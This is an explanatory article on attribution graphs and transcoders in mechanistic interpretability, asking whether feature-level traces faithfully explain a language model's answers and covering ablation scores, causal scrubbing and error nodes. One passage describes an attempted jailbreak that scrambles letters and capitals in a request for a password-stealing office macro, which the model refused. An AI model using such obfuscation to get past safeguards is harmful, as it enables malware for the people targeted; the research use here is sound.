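# Are feature-level traces a faithful account of why a language model gives its answer?

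## How is a feature-level trace of an answer made?

A feature-level trace is an account of why a language model gave a particular answer, presented as a chain of causes inside the model. The links in the chain are features, which are units that a second model learns while it imitates parts of the first. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many match a concept that a person can name. Such traces belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks do by examining their internal computations. The main kind is the attribution graph, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025 and several other groups have since rebuilt.

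In one of the original examples, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so its acronym was most likely not in the model's training data. According to the attribution graph, features that respond to the word "Digital" activated features that favour a D in the next free place of the acronym. In the same way, features for "Analytics" and "Group" activated features that favour an A and a G in the places after it. These letter features then activated others that favour "DAG" as a whole. Features that respond to the inside of an acronym, or to an N at the start of one, also contributed.

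The account is plausible, and it is roughly how a person would do the task, but the researchers derived it from an imitation of the model rather than from the model itself. They built the imitation in several stages, and a choice at any stage can change what the trace contains.

### What happens inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (The 18-layer model has a special "Caps Lock" token, so the token it really produced was "dag".) The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector and overwrites nothing. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token's vector plus all that the earlier layers have added, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,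 a survey of the field, write it as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the two terms in the sum are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$. There is one such stream for each token position. People in the field say that a component "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it. Reading here means multiplying the stream by a matrix or a vector, and writing means adding a vector to it.

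The first part of a layer, attention, moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For each position, a head computes a set of weights (the attention pattern) over that position and the ones before it. It uses these weights to mix the information at those positions, and copies a linearly transformed version of the mixture to the current position. In the acronym example, the model predicts the next token at the end of the text, and only attention can bring information about "Digital" there from about five words back.

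The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a wider list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and uses a second matrix to bring the result back to the width of the stream. The original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The numbers in the wider list are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token.

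Anyone with access to the model can inspect all of this arithmetic. The difficulty is to find units in it that mean something.

### From neurons to features

Neurons are the obvious units for a trace, and early work found some with a clear meaning. But many others are polysemantic, that is, they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so a chain of causes running through them would be hard to put into words.

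The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one direction then picks up traces of the others. This interference does little harm as long as the concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one input.

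In the smallest case, two features share a single dimension, so one number represents both. One feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. If the two rarely occur together, the number's positive part gives the first feature and its negative part gives the second. Shi and colleagues note that as the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

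Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, when features have perfectly separate directions that don't line up with the neurons. The case against neurons has also weakened recently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned features meant to improve on them, and built a tracing method on neurons alone. Most work on traces still uses learned features.

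The best-known tool for learning features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes the vector of activations at one place in the network and computes a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The list is often at least 32 times as long as the vector, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source library for making attribution graphs. The SAE then rebuilds the original vector as a sum of directions, one for each active feature. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises feature activity. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues) connected fine-grained features like these into causal graphs. Such a graph, called a circuit, shows part of the model's computation as nodes with information flowing between them.

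An SAE describes the network's state at one place, but a trace needs to describe how one state led to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why this is difficult with SAEs. An SAE feature is typically a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To follow the effect of a feature before an MLP on a feature after it, a researcher has to go through all of those neurons, and the result holds only for the input tested. For example, if an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames switched on a later feature, it does not show whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether Polish surnames would do so in another sentence.

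### Transcoders

Their remedy was to imitate the MLP itself. A transcoder receives the same input $x$ as an MLP layer, and training pushes it to predict that layer's output by way of a few active features:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The list $z$ holds the feature activations. Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$, which determines how strongly the input activates it, and a decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$, which the transcoder multiplies by that activation and adds to its output. The training loss is the squared difference between $TC(x)$ and the MLP's true output, plus a penalty on the total activation in $z$.

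A feature can now reach across the nonlinear step. Its decoder vector goes into the residual stream, and the encoder vector of a later feature reads from the same stream. At one token position, the direct contribution of the earlier feature to the later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of those two vectors. The activation depends on the input, but the dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes a connection that exists on every input, which the surname example lacked.

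Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The sample is small, and the researchers judged the features themselves.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained one transcoder for each MLP layer, an arrangement now known as per-layer transcoders, or PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use cross-layer transcoders, or CLTs, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer but may contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

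$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^\ell\right)$$

JumpReLU gives zero until its input passes a threshold and then lets the value through unchanged. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of all layers so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the sum of two terms. One is the reconstruction error over all $L$ layers, and the other is a sparsity penalty over all $N$ features in each layer:

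$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\right\|^2, \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\left(c\,\left\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\right\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ strings together all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises steeply from zero and levels off at one. A feature that is already strongly active therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty by becoming more so, and the whole term behaves rather like a count of active features. (Common sparsity penalties can also push a CLT towards circuits that the original model does not have, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues.)

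The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model of the time, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reach across layers because, in many models, successive layers amplify the same information. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features in the graph from per-layer transcoders (PLTs). In the CLT graph, this path was reduced to features in layer 1. On a capital-city prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they differ in shape from the original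 computation, which goes through all the layers.

CLTs take a lot of compute to train because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it can write to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor. Many outside groups use PLTs instead. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe graphs of both kinds in their introduction to a joint report by researchers from five organisations that had rebuilt or extended the method. In the tests the report collects, CLTs generally did better than PLTs even with the same number of parameters, though the gap was not dramatic.

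### The replacement model

A researcher can replace the original model's MLP layers with the features of a trained transcoder, leaving attention unchanged. The result, called the replacement model, accepts any text and predicts a next token.

The replacement model's predictions often differ from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on varied text, excluding easy cases by keeping only those where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the replacement's top choice matched the original's half of the time. A small error in an early layer changes the input to the next layer, where the transcoder makes a further error, and these errors accumulate through the later layers.

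Half is not good enough to explain one answer, so the researchers build a second version, called the local replacement model, for the prompt in question. They make two changes.

Researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record, at every layer and token position, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They then add these differences to the reconstructions as constants. Each difference appears in the graph as an error node, which affects other nodes but has no causes of its own because the transcoder does not account for it.

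They also freeze the attention patterns, and the divisors that rescale the stream before each component reads from it, at the values the original model computed. This removes every nonlinearity except the one inside the features. An attention head computes which positions to read from, which is nonlinear, and then copies information from them, which is linear. Freezing the attention patterns leaves only the copying. As a result, the graph can show what information moved from "Digital" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model moved it.

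After these changes, the local replacement model's activations and logits all equal the original model's on that prompt. The recorded constants would be wrong for any other prompt.

### Nodes, edges and a small example

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model at work. It has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. A feature that is active at two token positions counts as two nodes. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, leaving out whatever passes through a third. For an edge that starts at a feature $s$ and ends at a node $t$, the value is

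$$a_s \times w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is a linear weight. The weight adds up every route by which the source's decoder vectors can reach the target's encoder vector, whether straight along the residual stream or by way of frozen attention heads. Tokens and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so for them the value comes directly from the vector that they put into the stream.

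Because everything between two features is now linear, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation, the number that goes into its threshold function (leaving aside a constant bias where the transcoder has one). For example, if a source feature has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.5 to a target feature, the edge between them is 1.0. If the target's only other edges are 0.6 from a token and −0.2 from an error node, the total is 1.4.

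| Input to the target feature | Edge | Share of the absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| Source feature (2.0 × 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Token | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Error node | −0.2 | 0.11 |

The pre-activation is 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. If the target feature's threshold is below 1.4, it is active at 1.4 and becomes a source for nodes further up.

The software starts at a target and runs one backward pass through the frozen model. This gives the effect of all earlier nodes on the target at once, so the software does not have to follow every route separately. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models prepare words in advance, limits the trace to at most the 7,500 most influential features and the ten most likely outputs. With these limits, the process takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

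### Cutting the graph down

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, too many to read. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node matters to the output through all paths, direct and indirect. They replace every edge with its absolute value and divide by the total going into the same target, which gives the shares in the last column of the table. The error node has a positive share even though its effect on the target was negative, because the measure ignores direction.

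Call the table of all these shares $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The matrix $A$ holds the one-step effects, $A^2$ the effects through one intermediate node, $A^3$ through two, and so on. Their sum is the indirect influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

with $I$ for the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because effects run only forwards through the model.

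Suppose the "DAG" logit receives 0.8 of its input from the target feature and 0.2 directly from the source feature. The source feature's total influence on the logit is 0.2 plus 0.8 × 0.56 through the target feature, or about 0.64. The token's influence is 0.8 × 0.33, or about 0.27, and the error node's is about 0.09. When there are several outputs, the method averages the influence on each, weighted by the output's probability.

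Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, then keeps the strongest edges among those nodes up to about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues picked these thresholds by hand to balance completeness against legibility. Pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. The size of the graph depends heavily on the node threshold. For another invented acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. The smallest graph makes the computation look much simpler, even though the model is the same in all three cases.

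A pruned graph can still hold hundreds of nodes, many of which seem to play the same role. In the acronym graph, three separate features respond to the word "Digital", each most strongly to different capitalisation or contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into a supernode, a group they treat as one unit. They group features by hand, using the texts that activate the features, the tokens the features promote, or the edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

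People also name the boxes. A researcher looks at the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and the output tokens it makes more likely, then writes a label such as "say DAG".

The drawing for the "DAG" example is thus made of supernodes. The "say D_" box contains six features and the "say _A" box only one. "Analytics" acts mostly through the chain "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", whose features are in layer 13 and above. The words also have arrows straight to the logit, which represent effects that pass through attention heads without going through another MLP. "National" hardly appears in the drawing. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by influencing where attention heads attend, which the frozen attention patterns hide. They also deliberately leave necessary but uninteresting features out of drawings like this one, such as those for "this is a math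 problem" in a sum.

In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues liken the graphs to execution traces, which log one run of a program. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

### What an exact match leaves open

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the public version of the method, says attribution graphs "(partially) reveal the steps a model took internally". For that to hold, the local replacement model has to reach its answer in the same way as the original. The two models agree perfectly because the error terms add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, which would produce an exact match even if the transcoder's weights were random. Their agreement therefore doesn't prove that they reach the answer in the same way.

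Small transcoder errors are better evidence, because the transcoder has to reproduce the output of every MLP layer as well as the final answer. That rules out many other ways of reaching the answer, but not all of them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could have no error on its training data and still have learned a different function, one that gives different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated curve at one point but becomes less accurate away from it.

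The small example shows how this can happen. The trace breaks the value 1.4 into 1.0 from the source feature, 0.6 from a token and −0.2 from an error node. Suppose that in the original model the value depends only on the source and equals 0.7 times its activation. When the source is at 2.0, this also gives 1.4, so measuring the value on this prompt could not distinguish the two accounts. If the source is set to zero, however, the trace predicts 0.4 and the original model gives 0.

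## What would it mean for a trace to be faithful?

In the small example, the trace gives the same value as the original model, 1.4, but attributes it to a different source. An explanation can therefore look right without being true of the model. A diagram drawn from this trace would look sensible, yet it would credit a token that plays no part in the original computation.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

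*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning that the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation.

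Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in a test of faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject usefulness as proof of faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations go with the right answers, but the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

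This warning applies to feature-level traces, because people name the features, group them and choose which ones to draw. The "DAG" trace is plausible because it resembles what a person would do, but that resemblance is not evidence that it is faithful. Traces do have an advantage over prose explanations, because every edge is a numerical claim that someone can test.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as all or nothing, and that the degree may differ between tasks or even single inputs. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, points out that researchers rely on indirect measures that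 rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. A claim that a trace is faithful therefore means little unless we know which standard the trace has met.

### Six standards

The standards in use run roughly from weak to strong.

| Standard | What it requires | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same output | The replacement gives the original's answer | A different answer |
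| Same activations | The replacement also matches the output of every layer | A reconstruction error at any layer |
| Sufficiency | The circuit produces the behaviour on its own | The behaviour weakens when everything else is off |
| Necessity | The behaviour depends on the circuit | The behaviour survives when the circuit is off |
| Same response to interventions | Changing a feature has the effects that the trace predicts | An effect of the wrong size or in the wrong place |
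| Same intermediate steps | The original goes through the steps in the trace | A step that the original doesn't take, or a real one that the trace bypasses |

The error terms ensure that a local replacement model meets the first two standards on the prompt it was built for. The trace in the small example meets those two standards but fails the fifth.

Shi and colleagues use a similar scale for claims about features. Functional substitution is in the middle, where a reconstruction can replace the original activations without changing the model's behaviour. Mechanistic faithfulness is at the top, and they define it as predicting "internal and behavioral counterfactuals" that the account was not fitted to. They add that the levels describe how much evidence a claim needs, and that one level does not always imply another. The same is true of the table, since a circuit may contain only real steps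 and still be too small to produce the behaviour on its own.

### Scoring sufficiency and necessity

To test whether a circuit is sufficient or necessary, researchers have to switch off parts of the model, which they call ablation. The simplest way is to set an activation to zero, but later components may rely on its usual value, so zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the behaviour being studied. A common alternative is mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over many prompts. This removes what varies between the prompts and keeps what they have in common.

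The choice of prompts for the average matters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They averaged over sentences with three different names, because averaging over sentences like the original would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which helps the model find the answer.

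Let $m$ be a score for the behaviour, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many prompts. Write $m(M)$ for the score of the full model, $m(\emptyset)$ for the score with everything ablated, $m(C)$ for the circuit alone and $m(M\setminus C)$ for the rest of the model alone. Marks and colleagues then measure

$$\text{ablation faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{ablation completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

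They call these simply faithfulness and completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Suppose the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1, the circuit alone 4 and the rest of the model alone 2. The circuit keeps three of the four points lost under full ablation, so ablation faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. The rest of the model keeps one of the four, so ablation completeness is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. The two values add up to 1 in this example, but they don't have to.

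The word "completeness" is confusing here because a low value is good. Attribution graphs have a different "completeness score", which measures how little of the graph's influence comes from error nodes, so a high value is good.

Ablation faithfulness is not a true percentage either, because it falls below zero when the circuit alone does worse than the fully ablated model. It also depends on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports both effects for circuits found automatically in GPT-2, on the same kind of task as the Mary and John one. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on the three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85.

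### How much the readable circuits explain

Marks and colleagues applied these measures to circuits made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, and Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural.

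To find a circuit, they paired each sentence with one whose subject had the other grammatical number. They wanted to know how much the score would change if a feature took the value it has in the paired sentence. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated each effect by multiplying the change in the feature's activation by the slope of the score with respect to that activation, averaged over ten points between the two values. They kept the features and error nodes whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold.

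Small circuits did well on both sufficiency and necessity when tested on new sentences. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia, and about 500 did so in Gemma. Ablating only a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated the behaviour, even with all the error nodes left in place.

However, the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted are smaller. Shi and colleagues note that these circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, and the original paper confirms this figure for both the 86-node circuit in Pythia and the 223-node circuit in Gemma. Marks and colleagues adjusted the threshold to keep faithfulness above 0.2 while leaving the circuits small enough to annotate by hand.

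Their description in words rests on these smaller circuits and has two pathways. In the first, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote matching verb forms. The second starts the same way, but uses features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause to carry the number past "that the managers like". By the ablation measure, these circuits account for about a fifth of the behaviour. They also include error nodes, which nobody has interpreted, and the score covers only the later two thirds of each circuit. Marks and colleagues left out the early part because it mostly handles particular words, and the test sentences used different words.

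With a score of 0.21, the two pathways can't be presented as the whole explanation, but the score doesn't show that they are wrong. Many small contributions may be missing, or a later feature may need several inputs to pass its threshold and receive only some of them.

High scores on this task don't require features. Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta. But a high score shows only that the circuit contains the right parts, so someone still has to work out what those parts do.

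### When several mechanisms do the same job

Necessity can be too strict a test. A model might have two separate mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the answer, and a trace might correctly describe only the first. The first mechanism alone gives the full behaviour, so ablation faithfulness is 1. The rest of the model contains the second mechanism and also gives the full behaviour, so ablation completeness is 1 too, which is the worst score for a circuit that reproduces the full behaviour. The trace fails the necessity test because it is incomplete, even though every step in it is real.

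If the answer needs both mechanisms, the scores reverse. A trace of only the first has a perfect completeness score of 0 but a failing faithfulness score, also 0. Testing only for necessity would therefore pass a trace that leaves out half of the explanation.

Wang and colleagues found a version of the first problem in GPT-2. Their circuit of 26 attention heads reached 87% of the full model's score. It includes "name movers", which copy "Mary" to the output. But when they ablated all the name movers, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little copying took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that these backup heads learned to compensate because training randomly switched off parts of the network. A simple necessity test would suggest that the name movers hardly matter, although they do most of the copying in the intact model.

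To deal with this, Wang and colleagues used a different definition of completeness. Let $F$ be the average score and $K$ any set of parts from the circuit. They require

$$\left|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\right|$$

to be small for every $K$. The circuit and the full model should remain alike when both lose the same parts. In the example with two alternative mechanisms, removing the first leaves an empty circuit that can do nothing, while the full model still succeeds through the second. The difference is large, and it reveals that something is missing from the circuit.

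Nobody can try every set, since 26 heads alone have more than 67 million subsets. Removing random sets, or one type of head at a time, produced only small differences, but a search for the worst cases found differences of up to 3.09, when the full model's score was 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit, so ablation faithfulness alone would have favoured it. It was less complete, though, and did much worse when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of parts.

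### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check whether a circuit contains the right parts, but not whether those parts represent what they are supposed to. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, present causal scrubbing as a way to test hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the central idea is that an explanation implies which activations one can swap for activations from other inputs without affecting the behaviour it explains.

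Suppose an explanation claims that the "say D_" features respond only to the first letter of the word. If that is true, their input from "Digital" should be interchangeable with their input from "Domestic" in an otherwise identical prompt. The tester makes that swap and every other swap the explanation allows, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. If the model stops producing "DAG", the explanation is missing something important. Mean ablation would not detect this mistake, because it does not change the activations inside the circuit.

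Causal scrubbing needs a precise explanation. A label such as "say D_" does not determine which words are interchangeable, so a researcher has to decide that before running the test. A vague explanation can also pass unfairly, because if it treats every detail of the input as important, it allows no swaps and the model's performance cannot fall.

### Right predictions or the same steps?

Researchers disagree about whether a trace must meet the last standard in the table. Some who work with transcoders care about unfaithfulness only to the extent that it leads to wrong predictions about how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. For them, a trace that merges two steps into one is harmless until someone finds an input where it predicts the wrong result.

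This standard is easy to test, and some circuits have passed it. Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 that gets the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, so they predicted that repeating the other name too would cause more errors. When they tried this, the share of sentences on which GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23%. They admit that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

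Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made a less obvious prediction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models with most weights set to zero to make the circuits easier to read. One model had to decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. Its circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should be weaker in longer lists. As expected, the model failed on longer lists. Ordinary models of similar ability did too, but that doesn't show they use the same circuit.

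Others reply that a trace can predict the model's answer correctly for every input and still be unfaithful. One can multiply 23 by 14 by adding 23 fourteen times, or by the school method of adding 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230. Both methods give 322, and they agree on every other pair of whole numbers. If a model used repeated addition, a trace that showed the school method would never predict a wrong answer, but it would be wrong about how the model multiplies. Many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify but do not defend.

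Much of the disagreement depends on what one wants to predict. The two ways of multiplying give the same answers but respond differently to interventions. If someone changes the fifth running total from 115 to 116, repeated addition gives 323, but the school method has no fifth running total to change. People need to know about such differences if they want to edit the model or find out whether it calculated an answer or remembered it, but they may not if they only want to know when the model will fail.

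A trace can meet the stricter standard without showing every operation. It can treat twenty neurons or several layers as one unit, provided changing that unit in the trace has the same effects as changing what it stands for in the model. Leaving out a step becomes an error when the trace has an arrow that skips an intermediate result the model's answer depends on. Researchers can check for this directly in a toy model they built by hand, because they know its steps, but in a trained language model they have to infer the steps from interventions.

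## What does a trace leave out?

Some gaps in an attribution graph are deliberate, such as the nodes that researchers prune, and others exist because the transcoder is imperfect. Some of these gaps are visible as error nodes. But the graph doesn't show why attention moved information or why a feature stayed inactive, so a reader has to know in advance that these explanations are missing.

### What the features fail to reconstruct

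The largest cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have reconstruction errors of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures are roughly the share of the variation in the MLP outputs that the features miss. Ameisen and colleagues call the missing part "dark matter". They think it exists partly because their dictionaries are too small to hold a feature for every concept the model represents, and larger dictionaries did reduce the error.

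Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an independent replication, reports that its best CLT predicted the same token as the original model 59% of the time, compared with half the time for the 18-layer replacement model.

The missing part appears in a graph as error nodes, and researchers can't trace a cause back past them. This happened with an attempted jailbreak, a request worded to get past a model's safeguards. The user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro that steals passwords, but scrambled the letters and capitals in most of the words. The model refused. The graph contained refusal features at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so it doesn't show whether the model refused because of the request's meaning or its strange spelling.

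Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the request looks very different from typical text. But people investigating a jailbreak often need an explanation for this kind of input. The problem also extends beyond odd spellings. Lindsey and colleagues write in their joint report on rebuilding the method that error nodes are often too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

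### Two scores for the gaps

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. Both run from 0 to 1 and use the same influence shares as pruning.

The replacement score follows all the influence on the output back to where it starts. Every path has to start at a token or an error node, because nothing else in the graph lacks inputs. The score is the share that starts at tokens:

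$$\text{replacement score} = \frac{I_{\text{tokens}}}{I_{\text{tokens}}+I_{\text{errors}}}$$

where $I$ is the total influence on the output. The graph completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature and output $n$, let $\epsilon_n$ be the share of its direct input that comes from error nodes. The score averages the remaining share, and gives more weight to nodes with more influence $I_n$ on the output (the output itself has a weight of 1):

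$$\text{graph completeness score} = \frac{\sum_n I_n\,(1-\epsilon_n)}{\sum_n I_n}$$

The small example from earlier shows how the two can differ. The output received 0.8 of its input from the target feature and 0.2 from the source feature. The target feature received 0.56 of its input from the source feature, 0.33 from a token and 0.11 from an error node. Suppose the source feature gets half of its input from tokens and half from an error node. Its influence on the output, both direct and through the target feature, is 0.64, so 0.32 goes back to tokens and 0.32 to the error node.

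| | From tokens | From error nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Directly into the target feature | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| By way of the source feature | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The replacement score is therefore 0.59. The graph completeness score is (1 + 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.64 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.64), or about 0.83. It is higher because it counts each explained step, even on paths that later end in an error node.

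Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone". The CLT graph had a graph completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders (PLTs), the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs explain each step about equally well, but far less of the influence in the PLT graph can be traced all the way back to the prompt. One likely reason is that PLT graphs tend to have longer paths. If error nodes supply a fifth of the input at every step, 64% of the influence is still traceable after two steps but only 41% after four.

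A transcoder with a lower reconstruction error doesn't always give a better graph. In the joint report, giving PLTs an extra linear connection from input to output reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score. The same researchers also trained transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. This worked, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

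Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar mismatch when they used neurons in place of features. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the output. The result matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. With an error of 21.7%, the missing share of the explanation could therefore be larger or smaller than 21.7%, depending on what the missing part does.

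### What pruning removes

Pruning removes nodes that the transcoder did explain. To score a pruned graph, researchers count the removed nodes as errors by adding each one's output to the error node at the same layer and position, then calculate the score as usual. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Graph completeness score |
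|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers the score by 0.17. That loss may be acceptable for a graph that a person can read, and a researcher who suspects that something important is gone can restore some of the nodes by raising the threshold. This doesn't work for error nodes, because they have no removed features to restore.

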